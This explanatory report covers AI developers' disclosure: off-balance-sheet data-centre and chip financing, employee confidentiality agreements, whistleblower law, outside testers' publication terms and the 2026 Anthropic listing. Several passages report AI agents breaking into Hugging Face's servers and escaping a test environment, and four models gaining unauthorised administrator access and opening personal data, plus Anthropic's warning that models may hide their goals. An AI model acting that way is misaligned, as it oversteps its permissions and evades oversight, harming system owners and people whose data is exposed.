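Before Anthropic listed its shares, outsiders could learn a good deal about it from its suppliers' and investors' filings. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them by Anthropic. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings, so the count overstates how much they revealed. But TeraWulf, a data centre company, disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, and Amazon reported investing $8 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes.

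Other companies disclosed less. Broadcom, a chip company, guaranteed $29 billion of debt for Anthropic's computing. It had named Anthropic in a press release but referred only to "a customer" in its SEC filing. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, announced an agreement with Anthropic that press reports valued at $6.8 billion, but it did not mention Anthropic in its SEC filings. Each company decides what matters to its own investors, so a contract that is vital to a developer may be too small for a large supplier to report separately.

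These records also covered costs much better than revenue. Suppliers and investors had reason to report their dealings with Anthropic, but its many customers generally did not. An outsider could have estimated some of Anthropic's computing bills without knowing whether the company could afford them.

### Data centres and chips that other companies own

Off-balance-sheet financing lets a company use an asset while a separate entity owns it and owes the debt. In October 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital announced a joint venture to develop Meta's Hyperion data centre campus in Louisiana at a cost of about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. A special-purpose vehicle on Blue Owl's side borrowed most of the money by selling bonds privately to PIMCO and other bond investors.

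Meta builds and manages the campus and will rent it from the venture. Its first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. That would worry lenders who expect repayment over decades, so Meta also gave a guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves during that time and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, Meta may have to pay some or all of the difference.

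Under US accounting rules, a company must consolidate a vehicle of this kind if it has power over the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and also bears a significant share of its gains or losses. Meta concluded that it lacked the necessary power, so the debt stays off its balance sheet. That conclusion is a matter of judgement, and critics can fairly point out that Meta builds, manages and will occupy the campus.

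Lease rules further reduce the debt Meta records. It records a liability only once a lease begins, and only for the years it has committed to or is reasonably certain to use. The guarantee adds to that liability only the amount Meta will probably have to pay. Investors can read about the arrangement in the notes to Meta's accounts, but the debt on its balance sheet excludes the venture's bonds.

xAI used a similar method for chips. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a vehicle that would buy $5.4 billion of computing equipment and lease it to xAI. Nvidia, which makes the chips, was also an investor. The lenders' risk differs from Hyperion's, because chips lose value much faster than buildings and xAI was a loss-making start-up without Meta's profits. xAI was also private and published no balance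 sheet at all. The public learned of the lease because a financier chose to announce it.

Anthropic has a larger arrangement, which Cape Fear Advisors describes as a financing vehicle with about $35 billion of debt that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Information about it is scattered across the filings of Google, Broadcom, Apollo and the insurer Athene, so readers have to know which companies took part to find it.

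Developers have ordinary business reasons for using these structures. A separate company can give lenders a direct claim on a building or a set of chips, which may make borrowing cheaper for a developer with a weak credit record. It can also help reconcile the needs of insurers and pension funds, which often want long, steady payments, with those of a developer that may want to leave a site if demand falls. Joint ownership spreads the cost of a project that might strain even a large company. Subsidiaries can employ staff under local law or keep one project's debts apart from another's. Companies set up for these purposes could publish their accounts and still provide the same benefits.

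### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the report singled out special-purpose vehicles that depend on leases, purchase agreements and guarantees from large technology companies. Such arrangements make it harder to judge whether those companies could meet all their future obligations.

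Financing is circular when a company's investors are also its suppliers or customers. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its main shareholders, and about 9% of its revenue came from Microsoft and another investor, SoftBank. Alphabet has a similar link with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake. Rijo reports that Alphabet's expected future revenue from customers includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux. Such deals can be sound, since a supplier may have good reason to invest in a growing customer. But they make demand harder to judge, and one company's difficulties can reduce both its investor's sales and the value of the investor's stake.

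The Bank of England estimated that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX had more than $4 trillion in debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*. Faisal notes that the total is not a forecast of losses. Much of it will be rent and equipment bills that the companies can pay from their income. The cost of guarantees is less predictable because the companies pay only if someone else fails to. Alphabet alone had promised up to $98.5 billion to support other companies' data centres and power equipment, according to Rijo.

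This financing is not easy to follow, even though all six companies are listed on the stock market. Their investors can at least look for leases and guarantees in the notes to the accounts, whereas OpenAI publishes no such notes.

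## Confidentiality agreements with employees, local governments and outside testers

Company accounts contain little about how a developer tests its models or where it plans to build. Employees, outside testers and local officials know some of this first-hand, but many have signed contracts that limit what they can share. Publicly listed and private developers both use such contracts, although employees of listed developers have some extra legal protection.

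### What the contracts forbid

A non-disclosure agreement bars someone from revealing specified information, such as a model's design or a customer's name. Technology companies routinely ask new staff to sign one. A non-disparagement agreement bars criticism, even if the criticism is true and draws only on public facts. It usually appears in the papers people sign when they leave a company, often in return for money.

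An assignment of inventions gives the employer ownership of what an employee creates at work. A researcher who designs a better test for dangerous behaviour may therefore need the company's permission to publish it or use it in their next job. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, an employer can't claim inventions that employees make in their own time, with their own equipment and without using its trade secrets. But this rule doesn't protect inventions that relate to the employer's business, which for an AI researcher could include most useful ideas.

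Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. US law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, clearly qualify. Rivals could copy them, and criminals could misuse them, which gives people worried about AI safety a reason to want them kept secret too. A ban on criticism doesn't protect information like this. A clause that stops employees from speaking to a regulator isn't needed to protect it either, because the regulator can keep it confidential.

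Test results are a harder case because evidence that a model can help someone make a weapon may be useful to competitors and also important to the people at risk. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but not to a newspaper, to report a suspected violation of law.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and one of its safety research leaders, Jan Leike, left the company. Days later the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. People who refused to sign, or signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. Piper thought this equity was probably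 worth millions of dollars, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024).

Private ownership made the threat of losing equity stronger, because OpenAI's staff could not sell their stakes on a stock exchange and many who left would still have had much of their wealth in the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement and expected to give up his equity.

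Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He apologised for the clause and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI broad powers over employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but the documents show that the power came from the company's founding papers and not just from personnel staff overstepping their role.

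On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The ban remained where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Former employees still had to protect confidential information.

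The clause could have deterred criticism even if, as OpenAI says in its defence, the company never enforced it. People who kept quiet to protect their equity would have left no public trace, so nobody outside the company can tell how much criticism the agreements prevented.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included non-disparagement clauses in some of its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said the company would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

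### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on 4 June 2024, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", argued that developers hold much private information about the risks of their systems and have "only weak obligations" to share it with governments. It described employees as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers*, 2024). Employees can give a regulator or legislature the information it needs to act, though they are not usually a forum in Bovens's sense because they can rarely punish the company.

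VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reported that the signatories wanted developers to adopt four principles. Companies would stop banning criticism about risks, support open debate, and create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They would also promise not to punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

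That last promise is the hardest for a company to make. It would have to accept an employee's judgement that the other channels had failed, and it cannot make a leaked secret confidential again. The letter accepted that trade secrets need protection. But without some last resort, a company can ignore an internal warning and also stop anyone else from hearing it.

Whistleblowers had meanwhile complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, and on 1 July wrote to the SEC's chair. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for reporting wrongdoing, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024). Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reported that their lawyers argued these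 terms potentially broke three federal laws.

Their main argument relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break this rule. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees waive whistleblower rewards.

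Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa, wrote to Altman on 1 August that he was concerned the agreements might be stopping employees from making legally protected reports. Altman posted the same day that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, according to *OpenAI Open to Federal Safety Testing*. His post addressed the complaint about exit terms more fully than the one about reporting to federal authorities. The SEC normally keeps its investigations private, so the public may never learn what it concluded about OpenAI unless it brings a case.

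OpenAI later published its policy on how staff can raise concerns, which few other developers had done by 2025. The larger change since 2024 has come from legislation.

### Why many AI risks fall outside whistleblower law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. Suppose an employee believes that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon and that the company's tests are too weak to detect this. If no law requires better tests, the employee may have no violation to report. An ordinary confidentiality agreement could then bind them even if they are right about the danger.

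| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Staff of listed companies, and of subsidiaries and contractors | Suspected securities violations and certain kinds of fraud | Managers, federal agencies, Congress |
| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | Staff of listed and private companies | Possible securities violations | The SEC |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers' employees who work on the most serious safety risks | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
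| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees and contractors | AI-related violations, security weaknesses, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Managers, federal authorities, Congress |

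Protection under Sarbanes-Oxley depends on a company's ownership. Anthropic's employees gained it when the company registered its shares, and xAI's staff can rely on SpaceX's listing. OpenAI's employees generally can't use the law because OpenAI has no listed parent. They can still use Dodd-Frank if they believe OpenAI has deceived its investors, but they have to report to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley also protects reports to a manager. Neither law covers a danger to the public unless, for example, the company has misled investors about it.

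California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of AI developers who report a danger, even if it breaks no law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law covers any developer, whoever owns it, that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it also requires developers to publish certain safety information.

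A developer can't use a contract to block these reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns. But the new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors don't qualify, and an engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not either. The law also doesn't protect employees who take their concerns to the press.

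EU law protects more people. Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Staff may therefore be able to report a weak safety test as a breach, whereas in the United States it might only be poor practice. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. Contracts cannot waive these rights.

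Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who report dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken a law, and employees could not sign those rights away. The bill has not become law. Its requirement that a danger be "substantial and specific" may be hard to meet when the concern is about what a future model might do.

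### What people who left in 2026 could say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Coxon had researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at both companies. Within a day the posts had reached more than 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

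Coxon was free to criticise both companies by name. The warning was mostly about where they were heading and did not accuse Anthropic of a particular failure. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. Coxon left two months before any Anthropic equity would have vested, and so had no vested equity in the company of the kind at issue in OpenAI's exit agreements. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI.

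Anthropic did not immediately comment, but senior staff soon did. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei also agreed with most of the criticism but set out how the company would continue developing AI. These replies suggest that Anthropic tolerated harsh criticism from its own staff, but they gave the public opinions about risk and little new evidence for judging them.

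David Robinson had more direct knowledge of safety decisions, having worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken" and argued that its habit of releasing products and then fixing problems "guarantees periodic failures", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reported. One example was the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI had already disclosed that incident, and it responded to the essay by saying it continued to improve its safety measures.

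Coxon and Robinson could both make serious accusations without losing equity, which is a real change from the terms OpenAI used before May 2024. But SB 53 would probably not have helped Coxon, because Coxon's job was to build models and the accusations were made to the public. Robinson's work fits the law's definition of a covered employee better, but a magazine essay is not a protected report either.

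OpenAI treated the sharing of internal information more severely. In early October it confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Another, Mikita Balesni, believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

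OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not disclose what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished a serious security breach or a useful warning. The researchers feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak, which could happen even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

Former employees may also censor themselves because the limits of their confidentiality agreements are unclear. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes emotionally intense moments from a junior job at the company, chosen partly because sharing them did not break the spirit of the agreements. Readers can learn a lot about a company's atmosphere from such accounts, but less about its models.

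### Data centres under other names

Developers also ask local officials to keep secrets. A company looking for a data centre site often approaches a town through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name and gives the project a code name. Officials sign a non-disclosure agreement before they learn who the company is or how much power and water it needs. Meta, for example, used a subsidiary called Laidley LLC for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana.

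Google arrived in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, in 2005 under the name Design LLC. Local people called the development Project 02, and city officials who had signed confidentiality agreements would not discuss it. In 2021, while Google was planning to expand there, The Oregonian asked the city how much water Google's data centres used. The city refused to tell it, saying the figure was a trade secret. After the county's district attorney ordered the city to release the records, the city sued the newspaper, and Google agreed to help pay the city's legal costs.

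The city dropped the case in December 2022 and released the figures. Google's data centres had used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, and their consumption had nearly tripled in five years. The city council had approved a water agreement for the expansion in November 2021, about a year before residents could see these figures.

Such agreements are common in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby used public records requests to check 31 local governments with existing or proposed data centres, and found that 25 had agreements. The count includes data centres unrelated to AI, and one state may not represent the country.

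Companies have a reasonable case for some secrecy early on. Landowners may raise their prices if they know Google is the buyer, and a rival may compete for the same power supply. Towns also fear that a company will go elsewhere if they refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement. These reasons become much weaker once the company has secured its land, and they don't justify withholding its expected water use from residents before officials vote. Public records laws still apply to a town that has signed, but they usually exempt trade secrets. Agreements often require officials to tell the company about any request for records, which gives it time to object.

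### What outside testers may publish

Developers hire or invite outside organisations to test their models, and these tests may be the only independent check on a company's safety claims. The testers need confidential access, so they have to accept the developer's terms.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers must get written approval before they publish, and the contract terms are confidential. Anything they learn from using a model is also confidential if OpenAI has not released the model to the public by the time they want to publish. OpenAI says that it reviews reports to check facts and protect confidential information, and that payment never depends on the results. Several testers, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after such a review.

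The rule on unreleased models could still keep an important finding secret. If a test revealed a danger and OpenAI kept the model for internal use, the tester would need OpenAI's permission to tell anyone. A model used only internally can still cause harm, as the Hugging Face incident showed when agents escaped from a testing environment.

Other arrangements give testers more freedom. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models and private evidence. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its report, according to METR (2026). *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This tells readers whether METR thinks the missing evidence matters, though they still can't check it themselves.

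After the Hugging Face incident, Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company announced pilot projects with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks at the company but will not have access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the individual staff members, can ask for redactions and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

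Transluce did win important rights. It controls its own report, can publicly list the access OpenAI refused, and can say whether redactions affected its conclusions. It also takes no payment. A complete version of the report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can question the company's managers, but it belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

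Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before they speak substantively with an employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of testers and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

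Testers also have to accept some delay before publishing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems first. Security researchers commonly wait too, because publishing a weakness too early can help attackers. A fixed deadline would stop a company from using repairs as a reason to postpone bad news indefinitely.

A tester can also report only on what the developer provides. In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR and another research group, Redwood, data from only a limited period of its agents' unauthorised activity. The office also asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the groups' requests. OpenAI had no legal duty to answer, because the questions came in a letter, not a subpoena.

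## What stock market listings revealed, and what they left out

OpenAI could ignore a senator's letter, but a company must satisfy the SEC before it can sell shares to the public. The 2026 listings therefore let readers compare what outsiders knew about SpaceX's AI business and Anthropic before and after the law required disclosure. Zhipu's Hong Kong listing allows a similar comparison under different rules.

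### Confidential drafts

A company can begin the listing process privately by submitting a draft registration statement to the SEC. Agency staff read the draft, ask for corrections or missing information, and check the revised versions. Congress created this option in 2012 for smaller companies, and the SEC opened it to all companies in 2017. A company that goes ahead must publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. If it drops the plan, it can keep the drafts private.

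Anthropic's draft IPO filing stayed confidential for 147 days, from 1 June to 26 October 2026. When Anthropic announced the draft in June, it gave no financial figures and did not commit to a listing. The public filing was 335 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and the public had 24 days to study it before trading began on 19 November.

Confidential review lets a company correct mistakes before investors rely on them, and withdraw its filing without showing its accounts to rivals. But SEC staff do not audit the company. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Once the filing is public, customers and journalists who notice a gap in it have only a few weeks to point it out before the shares go on sale.

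### From leaked figures to audited accounts

Before October, clues to Anthropic's finances came not only from suppliers' and investors' filings but also from funding announcements and investor documents that had reached the press. *Anthropic's S-1*, Augment's reconstruction on an investors' website, combined those announcements and documents with SpaceX's registration statement, but contained no audited figures. SpaceX's statement disclosed its computing contract with Anthropic, the largest known Anthropic contract, five months before Anthropic's own filing appeared.

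Anthropic's accounts were more reliable than leaks but not always easy to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company reported a loss of about $80 billion even though its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to notes that investors could convert into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of what it owed on those notes, and that increase counts as a loss under accounting rules. If only the loss or only the cash flow had leaked, the figure would have been misleading.

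Estimates of Anthropic's computing commitments depend on what they include. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put total computing commitments at $750 billion. In a filing a week later, on 2 November, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments of all kinds, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

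A registration statement also comes with exhibits, which include the company's most important contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines Anthropic's 33 exhibits. One lets Anthropic pay for the chips it leases from Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it each quarter. Other contracts let Google tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue and limit Amazon's stake to 12%.

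The filing added the company's own assessment of some subjects that were already public. Anthropic had been in open conflict with the US government since February, when it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that it said customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

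Anthropic had also published a good deal about its own use of AI while it was private. Its *When AI builds itself*, released in June, included a March poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Tom's Hardware reported from the same release that Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's production software in May. Anthropic disclosed these figures voluntarily, although it had already submitted its draft to the SEC and may have had future investors in mind. Claude's share was over 90% by September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which cited a securities filing.

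| Subject | Before the public filing | After it |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Results | Announcements and leaks, with no audited figures | Audited annual accounts; Rijo reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 |
| Cash | Totals from announced funding rounds | $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz |
| Computing commitments | Individual deals, often from suppliers' filings | $417 billion in future leases; about $895 billion in commitments of all kinds by November |
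| Supplier and investor contracts | Short announcements | Texts of the main contracts, with some prices and targets blacked out |
| Large customers | Names in announcements and press reports | Case studies of Walmart, PayPal, Salesforce and others |
| Legal disputes | Court records and news reports | The company's view of how the disputes could harm it |
| Model incidents | Safety reports and research that Anthropic chose to publish | An account, under securities law, of four models that broke into outside systems |
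| AI's share of coding | Over 80% in May | Over 90% in September |
| **SpaceX's AI business** | | |
| Results | No official figures | A loss of about $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025 |
| Investment | Financiers' announcements, such as Apollo's on a chip lease | $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Large customers | Little official information | Anthropic's contract for $1.25 billion a month |

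Zhipu, which is far smaller, also had to publish its costs. Its prospectus reported revenue of about 312 million yuan for 2024 and a loss of nearly 3 billion yuan. It spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development, roughly 70% of it on computing services. Hong Kong prospectuses also usually give the share of revenue that comes from the five largest customers. US accounting rules require a company to report only customers that provide at least 10% of its revenue, and don't require it to name them. Zhipu too went through a confidential stage, and its figures became public only weeks before trading began in January 2026.

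### What counts as important to an investor

US disclosure law relies heavily on the concept of material information, which the Supreme Court defined in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). Northway, a shareholder in TSC, complained that the document asking shareholders to approve a takeover left out facts about the buyer's influence over TSC. A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder *might* consider it important. The Supreme Court feared that this low standard would bury shareholders in trivial information, so it required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Put another way, the missing fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

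In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) the Court applied the same test to decisions to buy or sell shares. When an event might happen, a company has to consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be, so a small chance of an AI disaster that would bankrupt the developer can be material.

The test works less well when the harm falls on people other than investors. Suppose a developer learns that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to a few hundred users a year, and expects to settle any lawsuits for $20 million. Those users have a strong reason to know, but an investor in a company with quarterly revenue of $17 billion, roughly Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026, may not care. As a developer grows, it can cause more harm before the cost matters to its shareholders.

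Some investors might reasonably want to know about harm to third parties. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies, for example, could lose money if one developer's product harms the others. But companies and courts usually ask how a fact affects the value of the company whose shares are for sale. Even the pension fund would have no financial reason to ask about injuries that never affect any company's profits.

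A company also has no duty to disclose a fact merely because it is material. It must disclose what SEC rules require, plus anything needed to keep its other statements from being misleading. No SEC rule specifically requires a developer to list its training data, describe what its unreleased models can do, or separate safety spending from other research costs. Information on all three stayed largely private after SpaceX and Anthropic listed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety, and the filing left that dispute open. A figure for safety spending would help resolve it but would not be enough, because a company can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

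Materiality also determines which contract details a company can black out. SEC rules let it remove those that it treats as confidential and considers not material. According to Rijo, Anthropic used this rule to withhold chip prices, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of computing capacity tied to Amazon's. Withholding the revenue targets is questionable, because $30 billion of funding is potentially at stake and an investor might well want to know how close Anthropic is to missing one. The company first decides what to remove, but SEC staff can ask it to justify the omission.

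### Ninety pages of risk warnings

Anthropic's risk section contains about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's listing document, by Mills's count. It fills more than 90 pages, while the risk section in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) fills 38. But length is a poor guide to candour. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies listings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks when they go public.

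The State of AI, a website, predicted before the listing that lawyers would translate the danger of extinction into more familiar business risks, because securities law assumes that the worst outcome is financial. Mowshowitz, who read the finished document, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most problems with controlling AI as ordinary ones. The main warning supports this criticism, because in it Anthropic told investors that AI "could pose" such risks without saying how likely it thinks they are. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more precise elsewhere, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%, according to Nolan.

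Other warnings are so specific that a company could hardly copy them from another company's filing. Anthropic said that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that a model with the wrong goals "could undermine that work". It also warned that it may become less able to measure how well its models' goals match what it intends, because the models have become better at hiding their objectives. It told investors that the whole insurance industry might not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe. Mills describes a passage about four models that gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information.

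Such statements also carry more legal risk in a registration statement than they usually do in a private company's blog post. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers of the shares sue over a false or misleading statement of material fact without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For example, Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models in those four incidents pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. If internal records contradicted that, shareholders could have grounds to sue.

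Liability is less effective at improving predictions. Warning about a risk helps protect the company against later claims that it hid the risk, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of and little reason to say which are likely. Section 11 also protects only investors, so a person whose data a model exposed could not use it to sue Anthropic.

The warnings did not deter buyers. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, 34% above the offer price of $83, and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Investors may still have believed the warnings, because human extinction would make every investment worthless and so gives them no reason to prefer another company's shares. For the same reason, a developer's share price is unlikely to fall much when the company discloses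 this kind of risk.

### OpenAI's decision to stay private

OpenAI announced its own confidential draft on 8 June 2026 because it expected the news to leak. The company wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that a listing "may be a while" away because some things it wanted to do, which it did not name, were "likely easier as a private company". Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had been more positive about listing in an April interview quoted by Fortune (2026), where she said that OpenAI already measured its revenue as a listed company would and that public markets were much bigger than private ones.

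In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports that Altman wanted OpenAI to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". The company had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of ability, to give safety research time to catch up.

This argument has some merit. A listed developer that paused for six months would probably see its share price fall, and its managers and employees, who are often paid partly in shares, would lose money. Shareholders might also sue. A private company has fewer owners to persuade and no daily share price to worry about.

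Safety was probably not the only reason for the delay, as OpenAI could also have had good commercial reasons to wait. In June, before Altman gave this explanation, The New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027. According to Ma, a top consideration then was SpaceX's listing, after which the shares rose and quickly tumbled. The Iran war had also unsettled financial markets.

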